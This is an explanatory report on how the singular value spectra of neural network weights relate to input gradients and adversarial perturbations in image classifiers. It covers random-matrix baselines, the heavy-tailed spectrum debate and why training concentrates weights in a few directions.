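# Singular value spectra of neural network weights and input-gradient structure in image classifiers

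## What are weight spectra, input gradients and adversarial perturbations?

An image classifier is a function that computes a score for each class ("cat", "truck", the digit 7) from an image's pixel values and outputs the class with the highest score. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, the weights, and adds a constant vector, the bias. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result.

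An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, so a change to the image is a vector with a direction and a length. Changes of the same length can have a large effect on a network's scores or almost none, depending on their direction. Researchers describe this unevenness in two ways. They can compute how strongly a weight matrix stretches vectors in different directions, which doesn't require an image. The full list of stretching factors is the matrix's spectrum. They can also differentiate the output with respect to the pixels of a particular image. This derivative is the input gradient, and it points in the direction in which the output changes fastest at that image.

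Much of the interest in both comes from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by searching for a tiny change to the pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that the same altered image often fooled other networks with different architectures or different training data. The 2013 work also tied these failures to weight spectra. According to *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), it used the largest stretching factor of each layer as a conservative measure of how sensitive a network could be. This measure bounds how far the output can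 move, but whether the spectrum also predicts the *directions* of the harmful changes is a harder question, and answering it takes some linear algebra.

### How a matrix stretches its input

The singular value decomposition writes any real matrix W as a product of three simpler ones:

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are the right singular vectors, which are perpendicular input directions of length one. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are the left singular vectors, which are perpendicular output directions of length one. S has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The factors in U S Vᵀ act on an input from right to left. Vᵀ splits the input into its components along the v's, S multiplies the i-th component by σᵢ, and U places the results along the u's, so W vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ. W turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the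 lengths of its half-axes.

The singular values of a matrix W are unique, but its singular vectors are less well determined. If σ₂ and σ₃ are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane of v₂ and v₃ can replace them. If σ₂ and σ₃ are close but not equal, a small change to W can rotate v₂ and v₃ a long way. A singular vector's direction is well defined when its singular value is far from the others, so a claim about "the 40th singular vector" means little if the singular values around it are close together.

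Three numbers summarize a spectrum. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value, σ₁, which is the most that W can lengthen any vector of length one. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values (equivalently, of all the squared entries of W), so it measures the total amount of stretching. Their squared ratio is the stable rank:

stable rank of W = ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

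The ordinary rank counts the non-zero singular values, so a tiny change to the entries of a matrix can alter it, whereas the stable rank changes smoothly. The stable rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, give the example of a matrix with n singular values, each half the one before it (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). Its rank is n, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however large n is. Such a matrix is approximately low-rank, since a few singular directions account for nearly all of its action.

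The stable rank is smoother than the rank, but unlike the rank, it can be larger for a product of matrices than for one of the factors. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can raise its stable rank to the maximum or lower it to the minimum. A network is roughly a product of matrices, so the stable ranks of its layers don't determine how many directions matter to the whole network.

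### From one matrix to a whole network

What makes a network only "more or less" a product of matrices is the nonlinear function between the layers. The usual choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given image x, then, each unit of the network either passes its value on unchanged (it is active) or outputs zero. That is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. With L layers, the derivative of all the scores with respect to all the pixels is

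J(x) = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁

This matrix is the network's Jacobian at x. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image, also fit the formula because each is equivalent to multiplication by a large structured matrix. The biases drop out of the derivative, although they help determine which units are active. Only the D's in the formula depend on the image x.

Nearby images usually share the same active units. A set of inputs that all do so is a linear region, and within it the network is a single affine map, that is, a fixed matrix plus a constant. For a small change δ that stays inside the region of x,

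f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x) δ

holds exactly, as Roth and colleagues point out; beyond the region's edge it is an approximation. Each region is convex, by a lemma in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). Crossing an edge need not change much, however. Two adjacent regions can even have the same affine map.

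The input gradient is the Jacobian boiled down to a single output. Let the vector a hold the weights that combine the scores into the one number of interest. For the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest rival, a has a +1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. For the training loss, a is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. Either way the input gradient is g = J(x)ᵀ a. If σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ now stand for the singular values and vectors of the Jacobian, this becomes

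g = σ₁ (u₁·a) v₁ + σ₂ (u₂·a) v₂ + …

The gradient is a weighted sum of the input directions vᵢ. The weight on each vᵢ is σᵢ(uᵢ·a), where σᵢ is how strongly the network stretches vᵢ and uᵢ·a is how much the chosen output depends on the corresponding output direction uᵢ. Even a direction with a large singular value contributes nothing if uᵢ is perpendicular to a.

Weight spectra give an upper bound on the size of the Jacobian. A diagonal matrix D of zeros and ones cannot lengthen a vector, so the spectral norm of J(x) is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, ‖W_L‖₂ × … × ‖W₁‖₂, for every possible image. Roth and colleagues warn that this bound can be arbitrarily loose. Their example is an ideal robust classifier that is almost constant around each class of images and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. The bound must hold at the sharp transitions too, so it is large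 even though the Jacobian at any actual image is close to zero.

### Small changes that flip the answer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image, found by search, that changes the classifier's answer. Its size is usually measured by one of two norms. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a limit on it lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that changes the answer on a large share of images, and that share is called its fooling rate. Their limits were 2,000 for the l2 norm and 10 for the l∞ norm, each about 4 per cent of the average for ImageNet images (about 50,000 and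 250).

The choice of norm affects the best direction for a perturbation as well as its permitted size. If the output is linear with gradient g, the best l2 step of length ε points along g and changes the output by ε times the length of g. The best l∞ step moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's entry in g, and changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute entries. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on that sum. With n pixels and an average absolute entry of m, the output changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays invisible. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they cancel on average.

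Their fast gradient sign method takes this l∞ step once, using the gradient of the loss at the original image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it caused an error rate of 99.9 per cent in a simple one-layer classifier and 89.4 per cent in a stronger network.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step it recomputes the gradient at the new point and, if the image has left the permitted set, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack and used it for adversarial training, in which the network trains on freshly perturbed images at every step. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were almost identical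 from run to run, but the perturbations lay far apart, at nearly right angles to one another. Some had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, which would be impossible for a linear score, because a step against the gradient lowers the score. So an image can have many adversarial directions, and its input gradient becomes a worse guide to them as the permitted perturbation grows.

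*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the predicted class, with no preset limit on its size. If the margin were an affine function of the image, the distance to the boundary between the two classes would be the margin divided by the length of its gradient, and the shortest path would run along the gradient. DeepFool treats the network as if it were affine, steps to the nearest estimated class boundary, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the class changes. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation was only 0.19 per cent of the length of the image, against 4.7 per cent for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sign method, which spreads its change over every pixel and so does badly when perturbations are measured in l2. It also had to use one ε for all images,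 large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of them.

### A worked example

A single layer W with three inputs, three outputs and singular values 3, 1 and 0.1 has Frobenius norm √10.01 ≈ 3.16 and stable rank 10.01/9 ≈ 1.11. Measured by stable rank, W has hardly more than one important direction, v₁.

A read-out now combines the three outputs into one score, with weights of 0.1 on u₁, 1 on u₂ and 0 on u₃. The classifier gives one answer when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Multiplying each singular value by its read-out weight, as in the formula above, gives the input gradient g = 0.3 v₁ + 1 v₂, which has length √1.09, or about 1.044. Suppose an image has a score of 0.4, which is its margin. The class flips when the score reaches zero, so a step in a downhill direction must have length 0.4 divided by the rate at which the score falls in that direction.

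| Direction of the step | How far W stretches it | Slope of the score | Length of step that flips the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 0.3 | 1.33 |
| v₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| v₃ | 0.1 | 0 | no step is long enough |
| the input gradient | 1.29 | 1.044 | 0.383 |

The direction that W stretches most, v₁, is a poor choice for an attacker. A step along v₁ has to be about three and a half times as long as a step along the gradient to have the same effect, because the read-out gives little weight to the component that W amplifies most. Alignment is the absolute cosine between two directions (0 for perpendicular, 1 for parallel). The gradient's alignment is 0.96 with v₂ and only 0.29 with v₁.

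Swapping the first two read-out weights leaves W and its spectrum unchanged, but the gradient becomes 3 v₁ + 0.1 v₂. Its alignment with v₁ is now above 0.99, and a step of 0.133 flips the class. The spectrum still gives a lower bound on the step length for either read-out. The spectral norm times the length of the read-out is about 3.015 in both cases, so no step shorter than 0.4/3.015, or about 0.133, can flip the class. The shortest step that does so is almost exactly this long with the swapped read-out and nearly three times as long with the original.

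The choice of norm can also change the perturbation's direction. Suppose v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the axes of three individual pixels. Under an l∞ limit, the best attack on the original classifier moves the first two pixels by 0.4/1.3 (about 0.308) each, and the perturbation's alignment with v₁ rises from 0.29 to 0.71. This increase comes entirely from the l∞ limit, but someone who measured only that perturbation might conclude that the attack partly follows the leading singular vector.

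### Three kinds of direction

It is easy to confuse the singular vectors of weights, the leading directions of input gradients and the directions in which the images vary, partly because the first two are the same in the simplest case. A linear classifier with one output has a single row of weights w. Its input gradient is w at every image, and its only right singular vector with a non-zero singular value is w scaled to length one. In a network with a second layer, as in the worked example, the singular vectors of the weights and the leading directions of the input gradients differ.

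The singular vectors of a weight matrix depend only on the matrix, not on the input image. Only the first layer's right singular vectors are directions in pixel space. Those of a deeper layer are patterns of activity across hidden units, so comparing one with an image perturbation requires mapping it back to pixel space through the earlier layers, and that mapping depends on which units are active.

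An input gradient depends on both the network and the image. To summarize gradients across many images, researchers average the outer product of each gradient with itself, g gᵀ, which gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the classifier responds most on average. Averaging the outer products instead of the gradients prevents gradients that point in opposite directions from cancelling. If every image has its own sensitive direction, however, the AGOP spreads out over many eigenvectors, and none of them describes any single image well.

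The directions in which the images vary most depend only on the images, not on the classifier. They are the leading eigenvectors of the pixel covariance matrix, also called the principal components of the data, and for photographs they include broad patterns such as overall brightness. Training links these directions to the weights, but a classifier need not be most sensitive along them. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a linear model's position as "accidental steganography" because its output depends only on the signal that lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far larger. In the worked example, the most stretched direction is v₁ and the gradient lies close to v₂. If the training images differed mainly along v₃, an image could move ten units in that direction with no effect on the score, yet a step of 0.383 along the gradient would still flip its class.

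## What do the singular values of a trained classifier's weights look like?

Training starts from random weights, so a random matrix of the same shape is the natural baseline for a trained weight matrix. A random matrix also stretches some directions more than others, but its spectrum follows a known curve. Departures from that curve in a trained layer may reflect something the network learned.

### The spectrum of an untrained layer

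Suppose the entries of a matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. Let n be the larger and m the smaller of its two dimensions. As the matrix grows, its singular values settle into the Marchenko-Pastur law, a distribution with sharp edges at

σ_max = s(√n + √m) and σ_min = s(√n − √m)

Between the edges, the density of singular values is

p(σ) = √((σ_max² − σ²)(σ² − σ_min²)) / (π s² m σ)

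and outside them it is zero. Uniform and Gaussian entries give the same curve.

Suppose a first layer connects the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from one of ten classes) to 512 hidden units. Glorot initialization, a common way to choose the starting weights, sets s² to 2/(n + m), which is 1/1792 here. The edges of the singular value spectrum are then 0.77 and 1.84. So even before training on any images, the layer stretches some pixel directions 2.4 times as much as others. It also sends 2,560 perpendicular pixel directions to zero, because it has only 512 outputs.

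For a hidden layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the same rule gives edges at 0 and 2, and the density is a quarter circle. The stable rank is about 128 (a squared Frobenius norm of 512 divided by a squared spectral norm of 4). The average gap between the 512 singular values is about 0.004, so an individual singular vector from inside this range means very little.

### A bulk with outliers

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the singular values of trained layers with the Marchenko-Pastur law. One was a dense layer (one that connects every input to every output) of size 2,450 by 500 in LeNet5, a digit reader from the 1990s that they retrained on MNIST to 99.25 per cent test accuracy. The law fits most of the layer's squared singular values, up to an edge at about 3.5. A few lie between 3.5 and 5, and separate outliers reach almost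 25. The layer therefore stretches its leading direction about 2.7 times as much as any direction in the bulk that the law fits. For layers of this size, Martin and Mahoney put the random fluctuation of this edge at 0.02 or less, so chance can't explain the outliers.

They also tracked a small dense network as it trained on CIFAR-10. In one hidden layer, the Frobenius norm barely changed while the squared spectral norm doubled, so the stable rank fell by half. The layer's total stretching stayed about the same but became more concentrated in a few directions.

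A simple model that produces this pattern treats the trained matrix as a random matrix plus a low-rank matrix that holds what the network learned (the next section discusses why training should add something low-rank). If training adds a single direction with singular value θ to the 512-by-512 layer above, Martin and Mahoney's formula for the largest singular value of the sum simplifies to θ + 1/θ when θ is greater than 1, and to 2, the bulk's edge, otherwise. A learned direction of strength 2 therefore appears as an outlier at 2.5, while one of strength 0.9 produces no outlier, although it still changes the layer's output. An outlier is good evidence that a layer learned something, but a layer can also learn without producing one.

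### Does the bulk dissolve into a heavy tail?

Martin and Mahoney found that a bulk and a few outliers did not describe the spectra of larger networks well. They fitted the Marchenko-Pastur law to the dense layers of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, by varying s and judging the best fit by eye. No fit was good for the second dense layer, which is 4,096 by 4,096, even when they also varied the assumed shape of the matrix. The layer's spectrum had a long decline with no visible edge.

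They described this decline by a power law, in which the density of squared singular values λ falls off as λ^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. For AlexNet's second dense layer they found α = 2.25. If that fit is right, doubling a cut-off anywhere in the tail leaves a bit less than a fifth of the singular values that were above it, so no point on the scale separates signal from noise. They estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood, using a standard method that also chooses where the tail begins. Of the 32 ImageNet classifier layers for which they list exponents, 27 have an α between 2 and 4.

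From these observations they built a scale of "5+1 phases", which runs from untrained to over-regularized layers:

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits all of it |
| Bleeding-out | A few singular values sit just past the edge |
| Bulk and spikes | Clear outliers stand apart from a random-looking bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and the law fits the bulk badly |
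| Heavy-tailed | There is no edge, and a power law fits the tail |
| Rank-collapse | Many singular values are zero or nearly so |

LeNet5 is in the bulk-and-spikes phase, and AlexNet's later dense layers are in the heavy-tailed phase. Martin and Mahoney moved the dense layers of a miniature AlexNet from random-like to heavy-tailed only by cutting the batch size (the number of images per training step) from 500 to 2, and test accuracy rose as the batch size fell. They needed an extreme penalty on the size of the weights to produce rank-collapse.

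The heavy-tailed phase casts doubt on the idea that a few singular directions account for all of what a layer does. Martin and Mahoney say that a well-trained layer may have no good low-rank approximation. But they analysed only dense layers, and the ResNets and DenseNets in their sample each have just one, the final layer that computes the class scores, so the heavy-tail claim for those architectures concerns only that layer's weight matrix.

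### The case for a random bulk

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested many of the same layers and reached a different conclusion. They looked mainly at finer properties of the spectrum that nearly all random matrices share, rather than its overall shape, which varies from one kind of random matrix to another.

One such property is the gap between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, very small gaps are rare. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, a gap of size x has density (πx/2) exp(−πx²/4), which vanishes at x = 0, whereas independent random numbers would often lie very close together. Thamm and colleagues tested this formula on 22 trained layers, from small CIFAR-10 networks up to AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 on ImageNet. They did not reject it for any layer at the 5 per cent level, with p-values from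 0.16 to 0.99. The number of singular values in a longer stretch of the spectrum also varied about as little as theory predicts for a random matrix.

Thamm and colleagues then tested whether the singular vectors looked random. In a random matrix, the entries of each singular vector look like draws from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is set by the number of entries. Most singular vectors of the trained dense layers passed this test, and the ones that clearly failed had the largest singular values. They concluded that these networks store most of what they learn about images in a few large singular values and their vectors, while the bulk of the spectrum is left over from initialization.

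Martin and Mahoney fitted power laws to the tails of the spectra of AlexNet's three dense layers and VGG19's three. Thamm and colleagues fitted the same six layers and got the same exponents to two decimals. The two groups disagree about whether a power law describes the data at all. Martin and Mahoney compared a power law with several other curves and found that it, or a version that cuts off at large values, fitted best. Thamm and colleagues instead calculated how often data from a true power law would deviate from the fit as much as the real spectrum does. For AlexNet's second dense layer, this was about 4 times in 10,000, so the power law fails this test even if it fits better than the other curves.

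Five of the eight layers that Thamm and colleagues examined failed this test. VGG19's last dense layer narrowly passed, but its tail gets steeper as the singular values grow, and a power law with a cut-off fitted significantly better, so they rejected the pure power law there too. They did not reject it for AlexNet's last dense layer or for a convolutional layer of a small CIFAR-10 network. They agree that the spectra are heavy-tailed in a loose sense, with more large singular values than a random matrix has, but they regard the fitted exponent as a convenient summary rather than a property of the tail. Their conclusion about whether the tails follow a power law is better supported than the opposing one because their test is stricter.

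Their claim about the bulk is harder to establish, because random-looking weights can hold information. Their own example is a network that learns to copy another network whose weights are random. A perfect copy passes every test of randomness even though it has learned everything there was to learn.

Something close to this happened in one of their own experiments, where they trained a network in the "lazy" regime, in which weights move very little from their starting values. The network reached 50.4 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 55.2 per cent for normal training, but the spectrum of its second layer was almost exactly the Marchenko-Pastur curve. Restoring that layer's initial weights lowered the accuracy to 42.3 per cent, so the layer had learned something that its spectrum didn't show. When they subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones, the difference had large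 singular values with non-random vectors. This is consistent with the threshold described earlier, below which a learned direction can't be distinguished from the bulk. The subtraction isn't possible for a downloaded network if nobody kept its initial weights.

Thamm and colleagues found non-random singular vectors at the bottom of the spectrum as well as at the top in a network trained in the "rich" regime, where weights move a long way. They saw the same in a convolutional layer, but caution that it was too small for a reliable test. A direction that a layer has learned to suppress would have a small singular value, so the values below the outliers may not all be noise.

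### What would settle it

The most direct experiment is to delete part of the spectrum and measure the accuracy. If the learned part of a layer is a low-rank addition to random noise, deleting the whole bulk should barely reduce accuracy, and larger losses should begin only when the cut reaches the outliers. If the layer has structure at every scale, any cut should reduce accuracy, and the fitted exponent should stay the same when the fit starts further out in the tail.

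Martin and Hinrichs (2025) ran a small version of the deletion experiment in *SETOL*. (The theory of that name, borrowed largely from statistical physics, is meant to derive the heavy-tail observations from first principles.) They trained a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units on MNIST, then kept only the tail of each hidden layer's spectrum. One of their rules for choosing the tail keeps the largest squared singular values whose product, after normalization, is about 1. With this rule, test error was unchanged on average at every learning rate they tried, but accuracy on the training images fell slightly. The bulk seems to have held some information about particular training images and almost nothing that helped with new ones.

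Martin and Hinrichs present this as support for the heavy-tail theory, but it fits the picture of a random bulk with informative outliers at least as well. Under both accounts, the largest singular values should matter most to the classifier's performance. The accounts differ on the shape of the tail and the meaning of its exponent, and the deletion test doesn't address either.

*SETOL* makes the stronger claim that α = 2 marks an ideally trained layer. As Martin and Hinrichs raised the learning rate to 16 times its default, the exponent of the larger hidden layer fell towards 2 and the test error fell too. At 32 times the default, the exponent dropped below 2 and both training and test error jumped. The match between the two thresholds is striking, and it held over five random starts and again when they varied the batch size instead. But the learning rate changes many things about a network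 at once, and these results come from one small digit classifier.

The exponent α alone does not rank ImageNet classifiers by quality. Martin and Mahoney report a final-layer α of 3.02 for AlexNet and 3.54 for ResNet50, which is far more accurate. To compare networks of different depths, Martin and Hinrichs prefer to multiply α by the logarithm of the largest squared singular value.

They also respond to critics who found no power laws in weight matrices, arguing that a search is likely to fail unless it estimates the exponent and the start of the tail together. That may well be true of some studies, but it doesn't explain the six rejections by Thamm and colleagues, who report both quantities for their fits and reproduce the original exponents.

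People still use the exponents as a diagnostic. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) summarizes the usual reading, in which an α between 2 and 4 indicates a well-regularized layer, below 2 an overfitted one, and above 4 an under-trained, nearly random one. Martin and Hinrichs instead count everything from 2 to 6 as ordinary heavy-tailed behaviour. The two dense layers of InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, have exponents of 5.26 and 4.48, so they are nearly random under the first convention but normal under the second.

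### Convolutional layers stretch waves

Most of the evidence so far comes from dense layers, but most layers of a modern image classifier are convolutional. A convolutional layer stores only its small filters, called kernels. Thamm and colleagues made a matrix from these by writing each kernel as a row of numbers and stacking the rows. This is a reasonable way to test whether the stored numbers look random, but the layer applies a different matrix to the image, so the stacked matrix's singular values are not the factors by which the layer stretches an image.

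The matrix that does act on the image is enormous, but it has a helpful structure. Suppose first that the convolution is circular, so a kernel that runs off one side of the image re-enters on the other. Shifting the input then only shifts the output. Because a shifted wave is the same wave at a different phase, a circular convolution keeps a wave's frequency and changes only its strength and phase.

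A row of four pixels is enough to see this. The kernel (1, −1) subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, and for the last pixel the neighbour is the first one:

| Input pattern | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.41 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 1.41 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 2 |

The four inputs are mutually perpendicular, and so are the three non-zero outputs, which means the gains are the layer's singular values. The layer maps a uniform row to zero and doubles the alternating pattern, the finest wave that four pixels can represent. The two middle patterns are the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Because their gains are equal, any other two phases a quarter-cycle apart would also be singular vectors. The stacked matrix is the row (1, −1), whose only singular value is 1.41, below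 the layer's maximum gain of 2.

The architecture guarantees that the singular vectors are waves, but the weights determine which waves the layer amplifies. The kernel (1, 1), which adds neighbours instead of subtracting them, doubles the uniform row and reduces the alternating row to zero. A later section examines whether trained classifiers are sensitive to wave-like perturbations.

A real convolutional layer has several input channels (red, green and blue at first, learned features later) and several output channels, with a kernel for every pair. At each spatial frequency, the gain becomes a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, whose entries are the Fourier transforms of the kernels at that frequency. The singular values of all these matrices together make up the layer's full spectrum. Sedghi, Gupta and Long use this fact in *The Singular Values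 of Convolutional Layers* to compute the spectrum exactly. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32-by-32 grid, their method uses 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of one with 65,536 rows and columns. Each singular vector is a wave with a particular mixture of channels.

The random baseline changes as well. With 3-by-3 kernels whose entries have standard deviation s, each entry of a small matrix is a sum of nine weights with different phases, so its standard deviation is 3s. For 64 input and 64 output channels, the Marchenko-Pastur edges are 0 and about 48s. The stacked matrix, which is 64 by 576, has edges at 16s and 32s. Using the stacked matrix would therefore underestimate the largest gain of an untrained layer by a third and miss the directions that the layer almost erases.

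Most networks don't wrap images around but usually pad the border with zeros, which breaks the symmetry that made the waves exact singular vectors. In the four-pixel example, the last output becomes the last pixel minus zero, and the singular values change from 0, 1.41, 1.41 and 2 to 0.35, 1, 1.53 and 1.88. The layer no longer outputs all zeros for a uniform row, because it now detects a step between the last pixel and the padding. The leading singular vector is roughly (0.23, −0.58, 0.66, −0.43). It still alternates in sign and has an alignment of 0.95 with the perfect alternating pattern, but it is weaker towards the ends. The border matters less on a large grid: with a 3-by-3 kernel, padding affects 124 of the 1,024 positions in a 32-by-32 grid, but 12 of the 16 in a deep layer with a 4-by-4 grid.

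Many layers also use a stride, meaning they compute the output only at, for example, every second position. With a stride of 2 and wrap-around, the four-pixel layer has two outputs, the first pixel minus the second and the third minus the fourth. Both non-zero singular values are 1.41. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), a fine wave, now gives the flat output (2, 2). Frequencies that were separate without the stride now share an output, and a singular vector can mix the waves that share one. As long as the convolution is circular, the spectrum can still be computed exactly by putting the frequencies that share an output into one larger matrix.

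## Why does training concentrate the weights in a few directions?

A random starting matrix has no outlying singular values, so the large ones in a trained layer must come from the training updates. Each update is a gradient step, and most training recipes also shrink all the weights slightly at each step. These updates favour a few directions for several reasons, although under some conditions they don't.

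### A gradient step has low rank

Suppose a dense layer receives the vector h from the layer below and outputs z = W h. For one image, let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to z. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is the outer product δ hᵀ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of hᵀ, so it has rank one however large the layer is. A batch of B images gives the average of B such matrices, which has rank at most B. With a batch of 16, one gradient step can change how a 512-by-512 layer responds to at most 16 perpendicular input directions.

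The images in a batch resemble each other, which concentrates the step further. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the entries of δ at the final layer add up to zero, so that layer's gradient in a ten-class classifier has rank at most 9, even for a batch of thousands. The inputs to a layer that follows a ReLU have no negative entries, so the angle between any two of them is at most 90 degrees. They usually share a large component, which adds up over the batch.

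Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, extend the argument to convolutional layers. These layers apply the same kernels to many patches of the image, and each patch can add one to the rank, so a single image with a 32-by-32 grid of patches allows a rank of up to 1,024. In a layer with 64 output channels, this limit doesn't constrain the stacked kernel matrix, which has only 64 rows and therefore a rank of at most 64.

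Low-rank steps are not enough to produce low-rank weights. The starting matrix has full rank, and 32 steps with batches of 16 could together alter all 512 directions of the dense layer. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3,125 such steps. The weights become concentrated only if successive steps keep reinforcing the same directions or something removes the others.

### Strong patterns come first

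Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how reinforcement happens in a two-layer network with no nonlinearity. The network's output is W₂W₁x, so it can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently.

They assumed a squared-error loss and whitened inputs, meaning that the input values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The data then affect training only through the correlation matrix between inputs and targets. Its singular value decomposition splits the task into modes, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s. Let a be the strength of the same link in the network at a given moment, so that training is complete when a = s. Each layer contributes a factor to the link, b in the first and c in the second, with a = bc. Gradient descent changes each factor in proportion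 to the other one:

τ db/dt = c(s − a) and τ dc/dt = b(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. If b and c start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. A mode that is four times as strong grows at four times the rate, so a modest difference in the data becomes a very large difference in the network. The table shows two modes that both start at a = 0.001. Each layer's singular values are the square roots of the a's, which gives the last column.

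| Time (in units of τ) | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Stable rank of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 1.24 |

If training stops at time 2, the network has learned the strong mode completely and 5 per cent of the weak one. In general, a mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1), where a₀ is its starting value, so early stopping leaves out the modes with small s. A single layer would learn both modes at the same relative rate. Its equation is τ da/dt = s − a, so both would reach 86 per cent of their final strength by time 2. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) draws the same contrast between deep and shallow linear networks.

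The concentration in this model is partly temporary, since the stable rank rises again as the weak mode grows. The only permanent limit is the number of modes, which is at most ten with ten classes because the correlation matrix has at most ten non-zero singular values.

The exact solution also requires the singular vectors of the two layers to match from the start. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights followed it closely anyway, as did a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the task. ReLU networks can behave differently. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved that, for most datasets of two examples, gradient descent with infinitely small steps need not lead a ReLU network to even approximately low-rank weights. They also proved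 that sufficiently deep ReLU networks do favour low rank in several settings, so depth seems to matter here too.

### Weight decay removes what the data do not renew

Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖W‖_F² to the loss for each layer. With learning rate μ, a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) becomes

W ← (1 − 2μλ) W − μ × (gradient of the batch)

Weight decay multiplies all singular values by the same factor, 1 − 2μλ, as *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) points out, so on its own it leaves the stable rank unchanged. It concentrates the spectrum only because the gradient then restores some directions and not others.

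The two-layer linear network shows how selective this can be. With weight decay, the equation for a mode becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − 2λ − a)

A mode now ends at s − 2λ if that is positive and at zero otherwise. With λ = 0.6, the two modes in the table end at 2.8 and 0, and further training never brings the weak one back. In a single layer, they would end at s/(1 + 2λ), which is 1.82 and 0.45, and the ratio between them would not change. *Spectral Weight Decay* has to replace the usual penalty with the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, to subtract a fixed amount from every singular value of a single matrix. Ordinary weight decay has the same effect on two linear layers in a row.

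Galanti and colleagues have an argument that also covers nonlinear networks. Each step multiplies everything already in the layer by 1 − 2μλ, so the layer forgets old updates exponentially fast. Take the weights from n steps ago. Only a fraction (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ of them survives in the current weights, and the rest of the current weights is a sum of n batch gradients, whose rank is at most mBn. Here m is 1 for a dense layer and the number of patches for a convolutional one. If n is just large enough to make the surviving part negligible, it follows that the layer, scaled to norm one, lies within a distance ε of some matrix of rank at most

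m B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

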